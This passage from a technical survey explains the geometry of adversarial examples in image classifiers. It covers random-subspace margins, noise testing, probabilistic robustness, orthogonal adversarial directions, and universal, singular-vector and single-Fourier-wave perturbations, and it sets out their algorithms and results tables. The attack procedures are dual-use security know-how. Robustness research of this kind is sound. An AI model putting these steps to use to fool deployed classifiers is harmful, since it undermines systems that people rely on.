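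Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on LeNet, a small early network, with MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 with ImageNet. For each network, they took 1,000 images, drew a random subspace for each image, and used a method similar to DeepFool to search it for the smallest perturbation that changed the predicted class. They divided r_S/r by √(d/m), so that a perfect prediction would give 1. For subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions, the averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.10. With a hundredth of the dimensions, the standard deviation was 0.34 for LeNet on MNIST, where the subspace has only about eight dimensions, but at most 0.08 on ImageNet.

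These measurements support the √(d/m) rule for large subspaces, but they do not include single directions. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate that case with a photograph of a cauliflower that VGG-F reclassified as an artichoke. The random noise needed to change the label was plainly visible, while a perturbation chosen within a random ten-dimensional subspace was much fainter. They also tried a subspace that was not fully random, spanned by shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". An imperceptible combination of these words changed another image's class.

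They plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries instead of measuring κ, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The slices looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of different classes met. The curvature of some slices would satisfy the condition for m = d/1000, but a boundary can bend more sharply in directions outside the slice.

### Fixed budgets and other norms

Most attacks work with a fixed perturbation budget. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured how often such attacks succeed when they can change only part of the input. For each image, they chose a random set of pixel coordinates, ran 16 steps of PGD on those coordinates alone, and checked whether the network misclassified the result. They repeated this for many budgets and set sizes, using a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-9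 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, the success rate depended almost entirely on one quantity,

ε(dim V/dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here dim V is the number of coordinates the attacker can change, dim X is the total number, and p identifies the norm. For ℓ2, q is 2, which gives the same square root as before. For ℓ∞, q is 1, so the required budget grows faster as dim V shrinks. An attacker limited to 1 percent of the coordinates needs 10 times the budget under ℓ2, and 100 times under ℓ∞, to reach the same success rate as one who can change them all.

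The formula follows from the linear case. When an attacker can change only some pixels, the distance to the boundary is |f(x)| divided by the ℓq norm of those pixels' weights. A random fraction of the pixels holds, on average, the same fraction of the sum of |wᵢ|^q, and taking the q-th root gives the factor above. If the attacker can change only two of the toy classifier's pixels, the ℓ2 margin rises from 0.2 to 0.28 (a factor of √2) and the ℓ∞ margin rises from 0.1 to 0.2 (a factor of 2).

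An ℓ∞ budget depends on the basis, so this result applies to random sets of pixels, not to subspaces at arbitrary angles. For ℓ2, Godfrey and colleagues also tested uniformly random subspaces on MNIST and found similar results.

Attack success fell substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10 percent of the dimensions. This threshold depends on the attacker's budget, since a larger budget would let an attacker succeed with a smaller share of the pixels.

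The rule is unreliable for ℓ1 budgets. With p = 1, q is infinite and the exponent 1/q is zero, so under the formula the number of available pixels makes no difference. That is true of the toy classifier, whose weights are all equal, but usually an ℓ1 attacker wants the pixel with the largest weight, and a small random set will probably not contain it. How much the attacker loses then depends on how much larger the largest weights are than the rest.

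Godfrey and colleagues tried a correction that assumes normally distributed weights. On MNIST, it helped for the smallest sets but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the measured success rate fell at the largest budgets. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the attack was probably missing perturbations that would have worked.

They regard the close fit for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ as further evidence that locally linear behaviour causes adversarial examples. The evidence is somewhat weaker than they suggest, because the calculation needs only a nearly flat boundary, which can exist even if the score changes unevenly on the way to it.

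### Using noise to find or remove adversarial examples

If adversarial perturbations are so rare among random ones, sampling noise is a poor way to look for them. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved how poor it is for a flat boundary. If an input has margin r and the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius R ≥ r, then

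P(the noise changes the class) ≤ ½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, random noise ten times as long as the margin has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the class. For an image with 150,528 coordinates, the chance is below 10⁻³²⁸.

They then tested trained networks. For each image, they moved along the loss gradient to find the shortest perturbation that changed the class, then drew 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long. In the table below, the attack row gives the percentage of correctly classified test images whose class the gradient perturbation changed. The noise rows give the percentage of those images whose class at least one random perturbation also changed. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs, and the first three columns are medians over several two-class problems.

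| | Fashion MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 784 | 2,700 | 3,072 | 150,528 | 150,528 |
| Attack | 53.0 | 77.0 | 90.0 | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Noise, 2 times as long | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Noise, 5 times as long | 13.4 | 5.1 | 2.6 | – | – |
| Noise, 10 times as long | 57.4 | 36.1 | 40.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Noise was least effective on ImageNet, where √d is by far the largest. But on CIFAR-10 it succeeded much more often than the flat-boundary theorem allows. One cat image changed class under 83 of 2,000 perturbations (about 4 percent) at ten times the attack's length, although the theorem gives a rate of at most one in 10 million. If the boundary were flat, a 4 percent rate would mean that the margin was only about a third of the attack's length. The attack searched along a single gradient direction, so it may well have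 overestimated the margin. The boundary may also curve toward the image.

Training on noisy images did not remove the weakness. When Sutton and colleagues added noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel while training on CIFAR-10, the median share of vulnerable test images rose from 90.0 to 95.3 percent. Noise of up to 0.5 raised the share to 98.0 percent and lowered median accuracy on clean test images from 95.8 to 88.8 percent.

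The linear case shows why such training can achieve so little. Uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel has an ℓ2 length of about 3.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but it typically moves the image only about 0.06 toward or away from the boundary. A margin of 0.2 keeps nearly all the noisy copies on the correct side, so the training does little to enlarge the margin beyond that.

Noise usually misses adversarial weakness, but it reveals the weakness in an example constructed by Sutton and colleagues, where two classes fill the two halves of a ball and touch along a flat face. When the dimension d is large, most of a half-ball's volume lies within a distance of order 1/√d of its flat face. Noise of fixed length also moves an input toward the boundary by an amount of order 1/√d, so it changes the class with a probability that does not vanish as d grows. If a fixed gap separates the halves, this probability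 falls exponentially with d. Noise therefore fails to reveal the weakness when the inputs' margins are small but much larger than 1/√d times the length of the noise.

### What a noise test measures

A noise test measures how often a classifier fails. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines a classifier's probabilistic robustness at an input as the probability that its answer stays the same under a perturbation drawn from a stated distribution. The size and distribution of the noise are part of the definition, so a result for uniform pixel noise does not carry over to blur or rotation. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for when the distribution is not known in advance.

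The number of samples needed is easy to calculate. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that N independent samples all pass is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p with 95 percent confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

After 2,000 samples without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15 percent. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million samples without a failure. If k samples fail, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *CORE-RL* (2026) applies to reinforcement learning, is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5 percent. In Sutton and colleagues' tests, the predicted class of an aeroplane image changed under 4 of 2,000 perturbations, so the observed rate is 0.2 percent and the upper bound is about 0.46 percent.

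These numbers do not depend on d or on the network, but they do not measure the margin. For example, if a linear classifier has 150,528 inputs and the noise is ten times as long as the margin, three million samples would almost certainly all pass. It would be correct to conclude that the failure rate is below one in a million, but there would still be an adversarial perturbation a tenth as long as the noise.

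Simple sampling also gives no useful lower bound on the failure probability if no sample fails, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out for harmful outputs from language models. For rare failures, Zhao describes a more efficient method, adaptive multi-level splitting, which moves samples toward failure in stages and multiplies the stages' probabilities. For example, six stages with a probability of 0.1 each give an estimate of one in a million.

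Zhao considers a failure rate the right measure for safety in ordinary operation, where the risk only has to stay below an acceptable level. Worst-case robustness matters for security, because an attacker does not choose perturbations at random.

### Training for a low failure rate

Training against worst-case perturbations also lowers the failure rate under noise, but training on noise gives little protection against attacks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models. The table gives its results, in percent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform, with the stated maximum change per pixel, and the noise columns count only images the network classified correctly without noise.

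| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 0 |
| On uniform noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 0 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 46.34 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that methods designed specifically for probabilistic robustness may have limited practical use. This is less clear for weak noise, because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Multiplying the noise results by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that each network still classifies correctly. At a noise level of 0.03, this share is about 93 percent for standard training and 84 percent for adversarial training. At 0.12, it is about 45 percent for standard training and 80 percent for adversarial training.

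A newer method tries to combine the two approaches. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness and train networks to raise it. They write the bound in terms of the divergence between two probability distributions, but it simplifies to Markov's inequality:

P(failure) ≤ (average loss under noise)/(smallest loss at which the classifier fails).

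With the usual cross-entropy loss, the denominator is at least ln 2, because the classifier can fail only if it gives the correct class a probability of one half or less. Ordinary noise training is also meant to reduce the average loss under noise, but the new method draws its samples from regions of high loss, where failures are more likely. It corrects for that choice by weighting each sample in proportion to e^(−c × loss), where c is a positive constant. The weights keep the most extreme adversarial examples from dominating training. In the paper's experiments, the method consistently improved probabilistic robustness, and adding the same weights to ordinary PGD training also improved it.

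*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that, for some classes of problems, training a classifier to resist all but an arbitrarily small share of perturbations requires no more data than training an ordinary classifier, while training it to resist every perturbation can require arbitrarily more.

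## How many directions lead to a nearby boundary

Moving an input in a random direction usually takes it much farther than the margin before it crosses the boundary, but there can still be many directions in which the boundary is close. These directions may be orthogonal, and other inputs or other networks may share them. If there are many, defending against one leaves the classifier vulnerable to the others.

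### Counting directions around the gradient

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted orthogonal perturbations that each fool a network. Their method, the Gradient Aligned Adversarial Subspace (GAAS), relies on a fact about angles. In d dimensions, the largest number of orthogonal unit directions that can each have a cosine of α or more with the gradient is

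k = min(d, ⌊1/α²⌋),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The proof is short:

1. Scale the gradient to length 1. The squares of its components along k orthogonal unit directions add up to at most 1, by Pythagoras' theorem.
2. Each of those squares is at least α², so kα² ≤ 1.
3. To reach this limit, rotate the coordinates until the gradient's first k coordinates are all 1/√k and the rest are zero. The first k axes then each have a cosine of 1/√k with the gradient, which is at least α.

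For the four-pixel classifier, α = 1/2 gives four directions. The direction that darkens any single pixel has a cosine of 1/2 with the shortest path and reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.4, twice the margin. Raising α to 0.7 allows only two directions, such as darkening the first two pixels together and darkening the last two together. Each reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.28.

For a linear classifier with margin r, a perturbation budget of ε allows ⌊(ε/r)²⌋ orthogonal adversarial directions, up to the input dimension d. If ε is ten times r, there can be 100 such directions. They all exploit the same weakness, because each works only through its component along the same gradient.

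For a network, Tramèr and colleagues look for perturbations that raise the loss L by a chosen amount γ, so they set α = γ/(ε‖∇L‖₂). (The paper prints this fraction upside down.) They try several values of γ, test the perturbations on the network, and keep the set with the most successes. The table gives their averages for MNIST, using perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 5 that they built on one network and then tested on a second.

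| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions that fool the first network | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Of these, directions that also fool the second | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random combinations that fool the first network | 99% | 80% |
| Random combinations that fool the second network | 89% | 63% |

The most vulnerable inputs had over 200 directions that led to a nearby boundary. Random combinations of these directions also caused misclassification, which suggests that the directions enclose a continuous region of misclassified images. But on a flat boundary, reversing a successful perturbation moves the input away from the boundary, so at most half of all combinations could succeed if their weights had random signs. The success rates near 100 percent probably come from combinations with mostly positive weights.

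Another weakness of the counts is that Tramèr and colleagues clip pixel values to between 0 and 1, which can change the angles between perturbations. For example, the perturbations (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) to two neighbouring pixels are orthogonal, but if the first pixel is already at 0, clipping turns the second perturbation into (0, 0.1), which is at 45 degrees to (0.1, 0.1). *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) checked 100 MNIST images and found that clipping left no pair of GAAS directions exactly orthogonal.

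Similar counts have been found for data other than images. Tramèr and colleagues used 1,000 yes-or-no features to describe each app in DREBIN, a collection of Android apps for malware detection. They changed separate groups of at most ten features and found that, on average, 42 groups per app fooled one network and 22 of those also fooled a second. Changing ten random features did not raise the error rate.

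### Why models share directions

To learn why adversarial examples often transfer between models, Tramèr and colleagues compared the boundaries of a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. From each test input, they moved toward an adversarial example, toward the nearest input of another class, and toward a random point that the model assigned to another class. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the input in all three directions. The main exception was adversarial directions computed on the support vector machine.

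On MNIST, one neural network's decision boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. A perturbation that goes slightly past the first boundary is therefore likely to cross the second. Adversarially training the second network increased the gap to 0.63, which was still too small to stop perturbations of length 5 from transferring.

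The data can make different models vulnerable along the same direction, which an attacker can find without using a model. Tramèr and colleagues shifted every image in a set of handwritten 3s and 7s by a distance of 4 along the difference between the two classes' average images. This cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2 to 39 percent, a quadratic model's from 99.3 to 51, and a fully connected network's from 99.3 to 43. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9 to 76 percent.

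They also built a case in which perturbations do not transfer between models. They gave two central pixels opposite signs in every image of a 3 and equal signs in every image of a 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern, because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic model can multiply the two. Both models remained easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one no longer fooled the other, whereas more than 60 percent had transferred before the change. Accurate but fragile models therefore don't always share weaknesses, and are likely to do so only if they rely on similar features.

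### A greedy search on CIFAR-10

Paiton and colleagues looked for orthogonal directions one at a time, starting with the nearest boundary:

1. Find the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class and keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.
2. Find the shortest such perturbation that is orthogonal to the first.
3. Continue, making each new perturbation orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

Exact solutions are again infeasible for a deep network, so the search minimised 1/L + c‖δ‖₂ instead, with the constant c set by binary search. The search was constrained to keep pixels within their limits and the directions at right angles to each other, so no clipping is needed afterwards.

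This search can give a very different count from GAAS. On the toy classifier, it finds the direction that darkens all four pixels and then stops, because no direction orthogonal to w changes the score. On a linear classifier with ten classes, it would find at most nine directions, one for each incorrect class, ignoring the effect of the pixel limits. On trained CIFAR-10 networks, Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions for every one of 100 test images (ten from each class). They stopped at 50 because of the computation required, but that is already more than flat boundaries could plausibly produce.

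Curvature can create the extra directions. With the term −(x₁ − x₂)² from the earlier example, the search also finds the direction that raises the first pixel and lowers the second, where the boundary is about 0.45 away. Halfway between that direction and the one that darkens all four pixels, the boundary is about 0.24 away.

They tested a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet, each in two versions, one with standard training and one with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The paper's appendix lists accuracies for each direction and perturbation length. Dividing them by the accuracy on clean images gives the share of the 100 images, in percent, whose boundary is within a given ℓ2 distance:

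| Direction found | Standard, 0.1 | Standard, 0.25 | Standard, 0.5 | Adversarial, 0.5 | Adversarial, 1 | Adversarial, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 46 | 98 | 100 | 28 | 60 | 97 |
| 2nd | 34 | 95 | 100 | 7 | 40 | 94 |
| 5th | 17 | 92 | 100 | 4 | 28 | 85 |
| 10th | 12 | 89 | 100 | 4 | 19 | 81 |

With standard training, the tenth orthogonal direction still reached the boundary within a distance of 0.25 for 89 percent of images. Adversarial training moved the boundary several times farther away, but most images still had ten orthogonal directions that reached it within a distance of 2.

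The boundary can be close along each axis but far away between the axes. To test for this, Paiton and colleagues took the subspace spanned by the first n directions for each image, drew 100 random directions within it, and used a binary search to find the boundary along each. The distances grew smoothly with n, mostly over the first few dimensions. In a few cases the boundary was much farther away between the axes than along them, though this was less common after adversarial training. For one image's 50-dimensional subspace, the mean distance was 0.0933, and it varied by less than 1 percent when they repeated the sampling with different random numbers.

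The averages leave out many of the samples because Paiton and colleagues counted a distance only if the boundary point was a valid image, with all its pixels between 0 and 1. At some subspace sizes, this excluded up to 60 percent of the sampled directions for the standard network and up to 40 percent for the adversarially trained one. No valid image could reach the nearest boundary in those directions, so the averages overstate how uniformly vulnerable the subspace is. The problem is worse on MNIST, where most pixels are already close to 0 or 1. In six-dimensional subspaces of the standard MNIST network, about 90 percent of the boundary points were out of range, and for more than 95 percent of images the search found fewer than 30 directions.

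The greedy search can also undercount adversarial directions. As with DeepFool, each length is only an upper bound, and taking the shortest path first can use up the gradient that several other directions could have shared. With a budget of 0.4, the original toy classifier has four orthogonal adversarial directions, but a greedy search finds only one. The 50 directions it found are therefore not an estimate of the total number.

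### Curvature of the boundary

A boundary can bend by different amounts in different directions. Let F be the correct class's score minus a rival's, so that F = 0 on the boundary between them, and let H be the matrix of F's second derivatives. At a boundary point, the curvature along a unit direction v that runs along the boundary is

κ(v) = −vᵀHv/‖∇F‖₂.

If the curvature is positive, the boundary bends around the input and is closer in that direction than a flat boundary would be; if it is negative, the boundary bends away. In the modified toy classifier, the direction "first pixel up, second down" has vᵀHv = −4 and the gradient has length 2, so the curvature is 2, the same as that of a circle of radius 1/2.

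The shape operator collects these curvatures into one matrix. Its eigenvectors are the directions in which the boundary bends most and least, and its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, of which a boundary in d dimensions has d − 1. To study only a subspace, Paiton and colleagues project the shape operator s onto it by computing PsPᵀ, where the rows of P are an orthonormal basis for the subspace. Because networks built from piecewise linear units have no useful second derivatives, Paiton and colleagues trained versions with smooth units. They measured the curvature for 50 images, using ten adversarial directions for each.

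Boundaries near adversarial examples were more curved than boundaries between two ordinary test images. Curvature was also larger in the subspaces found by the greedy search than in random ones. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, especially in the adversarial subspaces. The paper shows these comparisons as graphs and does not list the networks' curvatures. A check on the WideResNet gave similar results but covered only ten images and eight directions.

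Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier studies used incorrect curvature formulas. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should be 1 divided by the radius. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, they report an average error of 0.1 for one older formula and about 150 for another. The smaller error is harmless because the formula gives nine correct curvatures of 1 and an extra zero for the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and a single error of 1 among ten values averages 0.1. The formula with the larger error, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's thesis, does not scale the gradient to length 1. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier experiments may still have computed the right curvatures.

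*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) measured the boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small networks. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few, more often negatively than positively. Paiton and colleagues also found mostly negative average curvature in networks with standard training. A boundary with this curvature can still stay close in 50 directions, because every boundary point Paiton and colleagues measured also had some positively curved directions. Different perturbations can also reach different parts of the boundary, with different classes on the other side.

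Fawzi and colleagues found that different images share many of the curved directions. They combined the most curved directions near 100 training images into a 200-dimensional subspace, then projected adversarial perturbations onto it. On average, the projection kept 0.64 of a perturbation's length for one network and 0.60 for the other, compared with 0.25 for random noise. The value for noise is close to the √(200/3,072) ≈ 0.26 expected from the √(m/d) rule. Noise within the subspace also caused many more errors than noise orthogonal to it.

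### Universal perturbations

If images share sensitive directions, a single perturbation might fool a network on most of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found such perturbations for ImageNet classifiers. Their algorithm builds one perturbation v from many images:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If adding v does not change its class, use DeepFool to find the smallest further change that does.
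3. Add this change to v, then return v to the nearest point within the budget.
4. Go through the images repeatedly until v fools the network on a chosen share of them.

"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" computed a single perturbation for each network from 10,000 training images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 10 on a 0 to 255 pixel scale. On 50,000 new images, the fool ratio ranged from 77.8 percent for VGG-19 to 93.7 percent for VGG-F. The perturbation made for VGG-19 also fooled each of five other networks on at least 53 percent of images.

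The toy classifier also has a universal perturbation, but only for one class. Darkening every pixel by slightly more than 0.1 changes the answer for every input with a score between 0 and 0.4. It cannot change the answer for inputs with negative scores, which would need brightening instead. One fixed perturbation can therefore change a linear two-class classifier's answer on at most half of a balanced set of inputs.

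Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether the many boundaries of a deep network have related orientations. For many images, they computed the shortest adversarial perturbation, which is perpendicular to the boundary where it crosses. They scaled these vectors to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. Its singular values fell quickly, which means that a small number of directions accounted for much of the matrix. They then compared perturbations of ℓ2 length 2,000, about 4 percent of a typical image's length, on a network called CaffeNet. Random noise fooled the network on 10 percent of images, a random vector in the span of the leading 100 directions on 38 percent, and the universal perturbation on 85 percent.

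Shared perpendicular directions explain part of this. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proved that if the boundaries are locally flat, every margin is 1 and all the perpendicular directions lie in an m-dimensional subspace, then there is a vector v of length √(em)/δ (with e about 2.718) such that either adding or subtracting v changes the class of all but a share δ of inputs. Importantly, this length grows with √m and not with √d. The bound is loose: with nine dimensions and a target of 90 percent of inputs, it allows a perturbation about 49 times the margin, not much below the factor of 55 typical of random directions on CIFAR-10.

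Their second theorem assumes that the boundaries near most inputs bend around them with curvature at least κ in most directions of a shared m-dimensional subspace. A random vector from that subspace is then likely to be universal with a length of only about 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ. To test this on a small CIFAR-10 network, they averaged the matrices of second derivatives at boundary points near 100 images and kept the most positively curved directions. Random vectors from the resulting subspace fooled the network on nearly 85 percent of new images. Their earlier algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors perpendicular to the subspace did worse.

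The vulnerability is also hard to remove by retraining, because a whole subspace is full of universal perturbations. In the 2016 experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on images altered with ten universal perturbations. A newly computed perturbation still had a fool ratio of 76.2 percent, down from 93.7 percent before retraining, and the ratio was 80.0 percent after a second round. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) proposes a newer defence and also considers targeted attacks, in which one perturbation moves many inputs into a class the attacker chooses.

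### Universal perturbations from singular vectors

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found universal perturbations without searching for the boundary. They looked for a pattern that strongly disturbs one of the network's hidden layers, expecting the disturbance to spread to the output. The layer's Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of rates at which its outputs change with each input coordinate, so a small perturbation v changes the outputs by about J(x)v. Stacking the Jacobians for a batch of images gives one tall matrix J, and the problem becomes

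maximise ‖Jv‖_q subject to ‖v‖_p = ε.

The solution for ε = 1 is called a (p, q)-singular vector, and other budgets only rescale it. With p = q = 2 it is the ordinary leading singular vector. For an ℓ∞ budget, p is infinite, and a version of the power method finds v as follows:

1. Start with any perturbation v that changes the layer, and compute Jv.
2. Raise the absolute value of each entry to the power q − 1 and keep its sign. For q above 2, this emphasises the outputs that change most.
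3. Multiply by Jᵀ, which turns the result back into pixel coordinates.
4. Keep only the sign of each coordinate, and use the result as the new v.
5. Repeat until v settles, then multiply it by ε.

The method needs only products with J and Jᵀ, which standard software can compute without storing J. In one of their examples, J would have taken about 30 terabytes to store. If the "layer" is the toy classifier's score, then J = (1, 1, 1, 1), and one round starting from the first pixel alone gives (1, 1, 1, 1). This is the right pattern, but the method doesn't determine its sign, because it maximises the size of the change, and brightening every pixel changes the score as much as darkening every pixel does.

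With q = 10, an ℓ∞ budget of 10 and 64 ImageNet images, the singular-vector method achieved fool ratios of 60 percent on VGG-19, 52 percent on VGG-16 and 44 percent on ResNet-50, using the best layer of each network. Setting q to about 5 raised the VGG-19 ratio to roughly 63 percent. The earlier algorithm took ten minutes to reach about 20 percent with 128 images, while the singular-vector method reached 60 percent in about one minute. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 also fooled VGG-16 on 60 percent of images and ResNet-50 on 47 percent, more than those networks' own perturbations did.

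However, a large disturbance in a hidden layer does not always change the network's classification. In VGG-16, one layer's singular value was more than five times another's, but its perturbation had a slightly lower fool ratio (50 percent versus 52 percent).

*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2025) restricts the same search to perturbations that change only a few pixels, and these also transfer to networks with entirely different designs. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports that even patterns as simple as a single wave can act as universal perturbations.

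### Isolated pockets or broad regions

The number of adversarial directions is relevant to a dispute about where adversarial examples lie. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they lie in scattered pockets, while Goodfellow and colleagues found that wrong answers persist over long distances. Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, because a number drawn at random is almost never rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that this does not explain why training would produce such a strange pattern.

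The comparison cannot be literally true of a network with continuous scores. If a wrong class scores strictly higher than the correct class at one input, it also scores higher throughout a small ball around that input. The disagreement is therefore about how large the misclassified regions are.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, added random noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers. Reliably removing the wrong label took noise much stronger than the perturbation that had caused it. The original images kept their labels under even stronger noise. These results are evidence against the adversarial images lying in small, round pockets, because such noise would push them out. The images could still lie in thin layers. The ImageNet classifier had 146,523 input coordinates, so random noise typically moves an image across a flat layer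 by only about 1/383 of the noise's length.

The measurements in many directions are stronger evidence that the misclassified regions are broad. Random combinations of GAAS directions mostly stayed adversarial, and Paiton and colleagues found the boundary close to the input between their axes as well as along them. They conclude that their results contradict the idea that adversarial examples are isolated. Their search stops at the boundary, though, so it measures how near the misclassified regions are but not how far they extend. The evidence that these regions extend further comes from the combinations that Tramèr and colleagues tested at a fixed length, and from the long stretches of wrong answers that Goodfellow and colleagues observed.

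Szegedy and colleagues were still right that adversarial examples are improbable. On CIFAR-10, a 50-dimensional subspace contains on average only 1.6 percent of a random perturbation's squared length, so noise can easily miss a misclassified region that extends in all 50 of its dimensions.

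## Sensitivity to Fourier directions in images

The Fourier basis describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an orientation and a spatial frequency, which is the number of cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry broad shading, and high frequencies carry fine detail. The structure of a convolutional network makes it respond more strongly to some waves than to others, and adding a single well-chosen wave can change its prediction on most images.

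### Waves and convolution

A convolutional layer replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of nearby pixels, using the same weights everywhere. At the image's edges it needs extra pixels, and with wrap-around padding it takes them from the opposite side. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato use the fact that such a layer is diagonal in the Fourier basis: it can strengthen, weaken or shift a wave, but it cannot turn one wave into another. For a single row of N pixels, the argument is short:

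1. A wave of frequency k has the value ω^(kn) at pixel n, where ω = e^(2πi/N).
2. Shifting this wave by one pixel multiplies all its values by the same number, ω^k.
3. A convolution with weights c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on adds up shifted copies of its input. Its output is therefore the original wave multiplied by λ_k = c₀ + c₁ω^k + c₂ω^(2k) + …
4. A stack of such layers multiplies the wave by the product of the layers' multipliers.

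For example, suppose a layer adds each of four pixels to its right-hand neighbour. It doubles the constant wave (1, 1, 1, 1), scales the size of waves of frequency 1 by √2, and removes the alternating wave (1, −1, 1, −1). A layer that subtracts the neighbour instead removes the constant wave and doubles the alternating one. Stacking three adding layers multiplies the constant wave by 8 and the size of the frequency-1 waves by about 2.8, so depth widens the difference in sensitivity. Because the waves are orthogonal, no mixture of them can grow by more than the largest multiplier, so the most sensitive direction is a single wave.

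Tsuzuku and Sato extend this result to stacks of layers with several channels, where the most sensitive direction is still a single wave, though its strength may differ between colours. The result also holds with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, and with batch normalisation, which at test time only rescales and shifts each channel. It does not hold for layers that keep only every s-th pixel, because they make some waves indistinguishable. For example, keeping every second pixel turns both (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) into (1, 1). The most sensitive direction of such a layer is a combination of a few waves.

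These results describe how strongly an input disturbs a hidden layer, not how much it changes the class scores. Many image networks end by averaging each channel over all positions. If such a network were purely linear, its scores would respond only to the constant wave, because every other wave averages to zero. The four-pixel toy classifier, which responds only to overall brightness, is an example. Only nonlinear units can make a network of this kind sensitive to other frequencies, and the theory leaves them out. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real networks are sensitive to single waves.

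### The single Fourier attack

Tsuzuku and Sato tested this with an attack that adds the same wave to every image:

1. Choose a frequency, given by two whole numbers for the horizontal and vertical cycles.
2. Combine the complex wave with its mirror image, so that the sum has only real values.
3. Scale the wave to the ℓ∞ budget, add it to each colour channel, and clip the pixels to between 0 and 1.
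4. Record the fool ratio on a batch of images, repeat for the other frequencies, and keep the best one.

The attacker needs only the predicted labels, not the network's weights or scores, and searches over two whole numbers instead of thousands of pixel values. Neighbouring frequencies also have similar effects, which makes the search easier. A small convolution kernel adds up only a few shifted copies of its input, so the factor by which it multiplies each frequency changes slowly with frequency.

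The table gives fool ratios in percent, first for random noise and then for the best wave. Perturbations were limited to 10/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 30/255 for the others. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| | LeNet | WideResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 / 0.4 | 55.8 / 90.2 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| Fashion MNIST | 5.4 / 12.5 | 11.4 / 48.1 | 8.3 / 83.7 | 12.6 / 56.9 |
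| SVHN | 3.1 / 64.9 | 5.2 / 90.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.6 / 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0 / 63.3 | 8.1 / 82.3 | 6.8 / 72.2 | 5.4 / 50.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0 / 83.4 | 26.4 / 93.7 | 25.9 / 95.8 | 22.5 / 72.3 |

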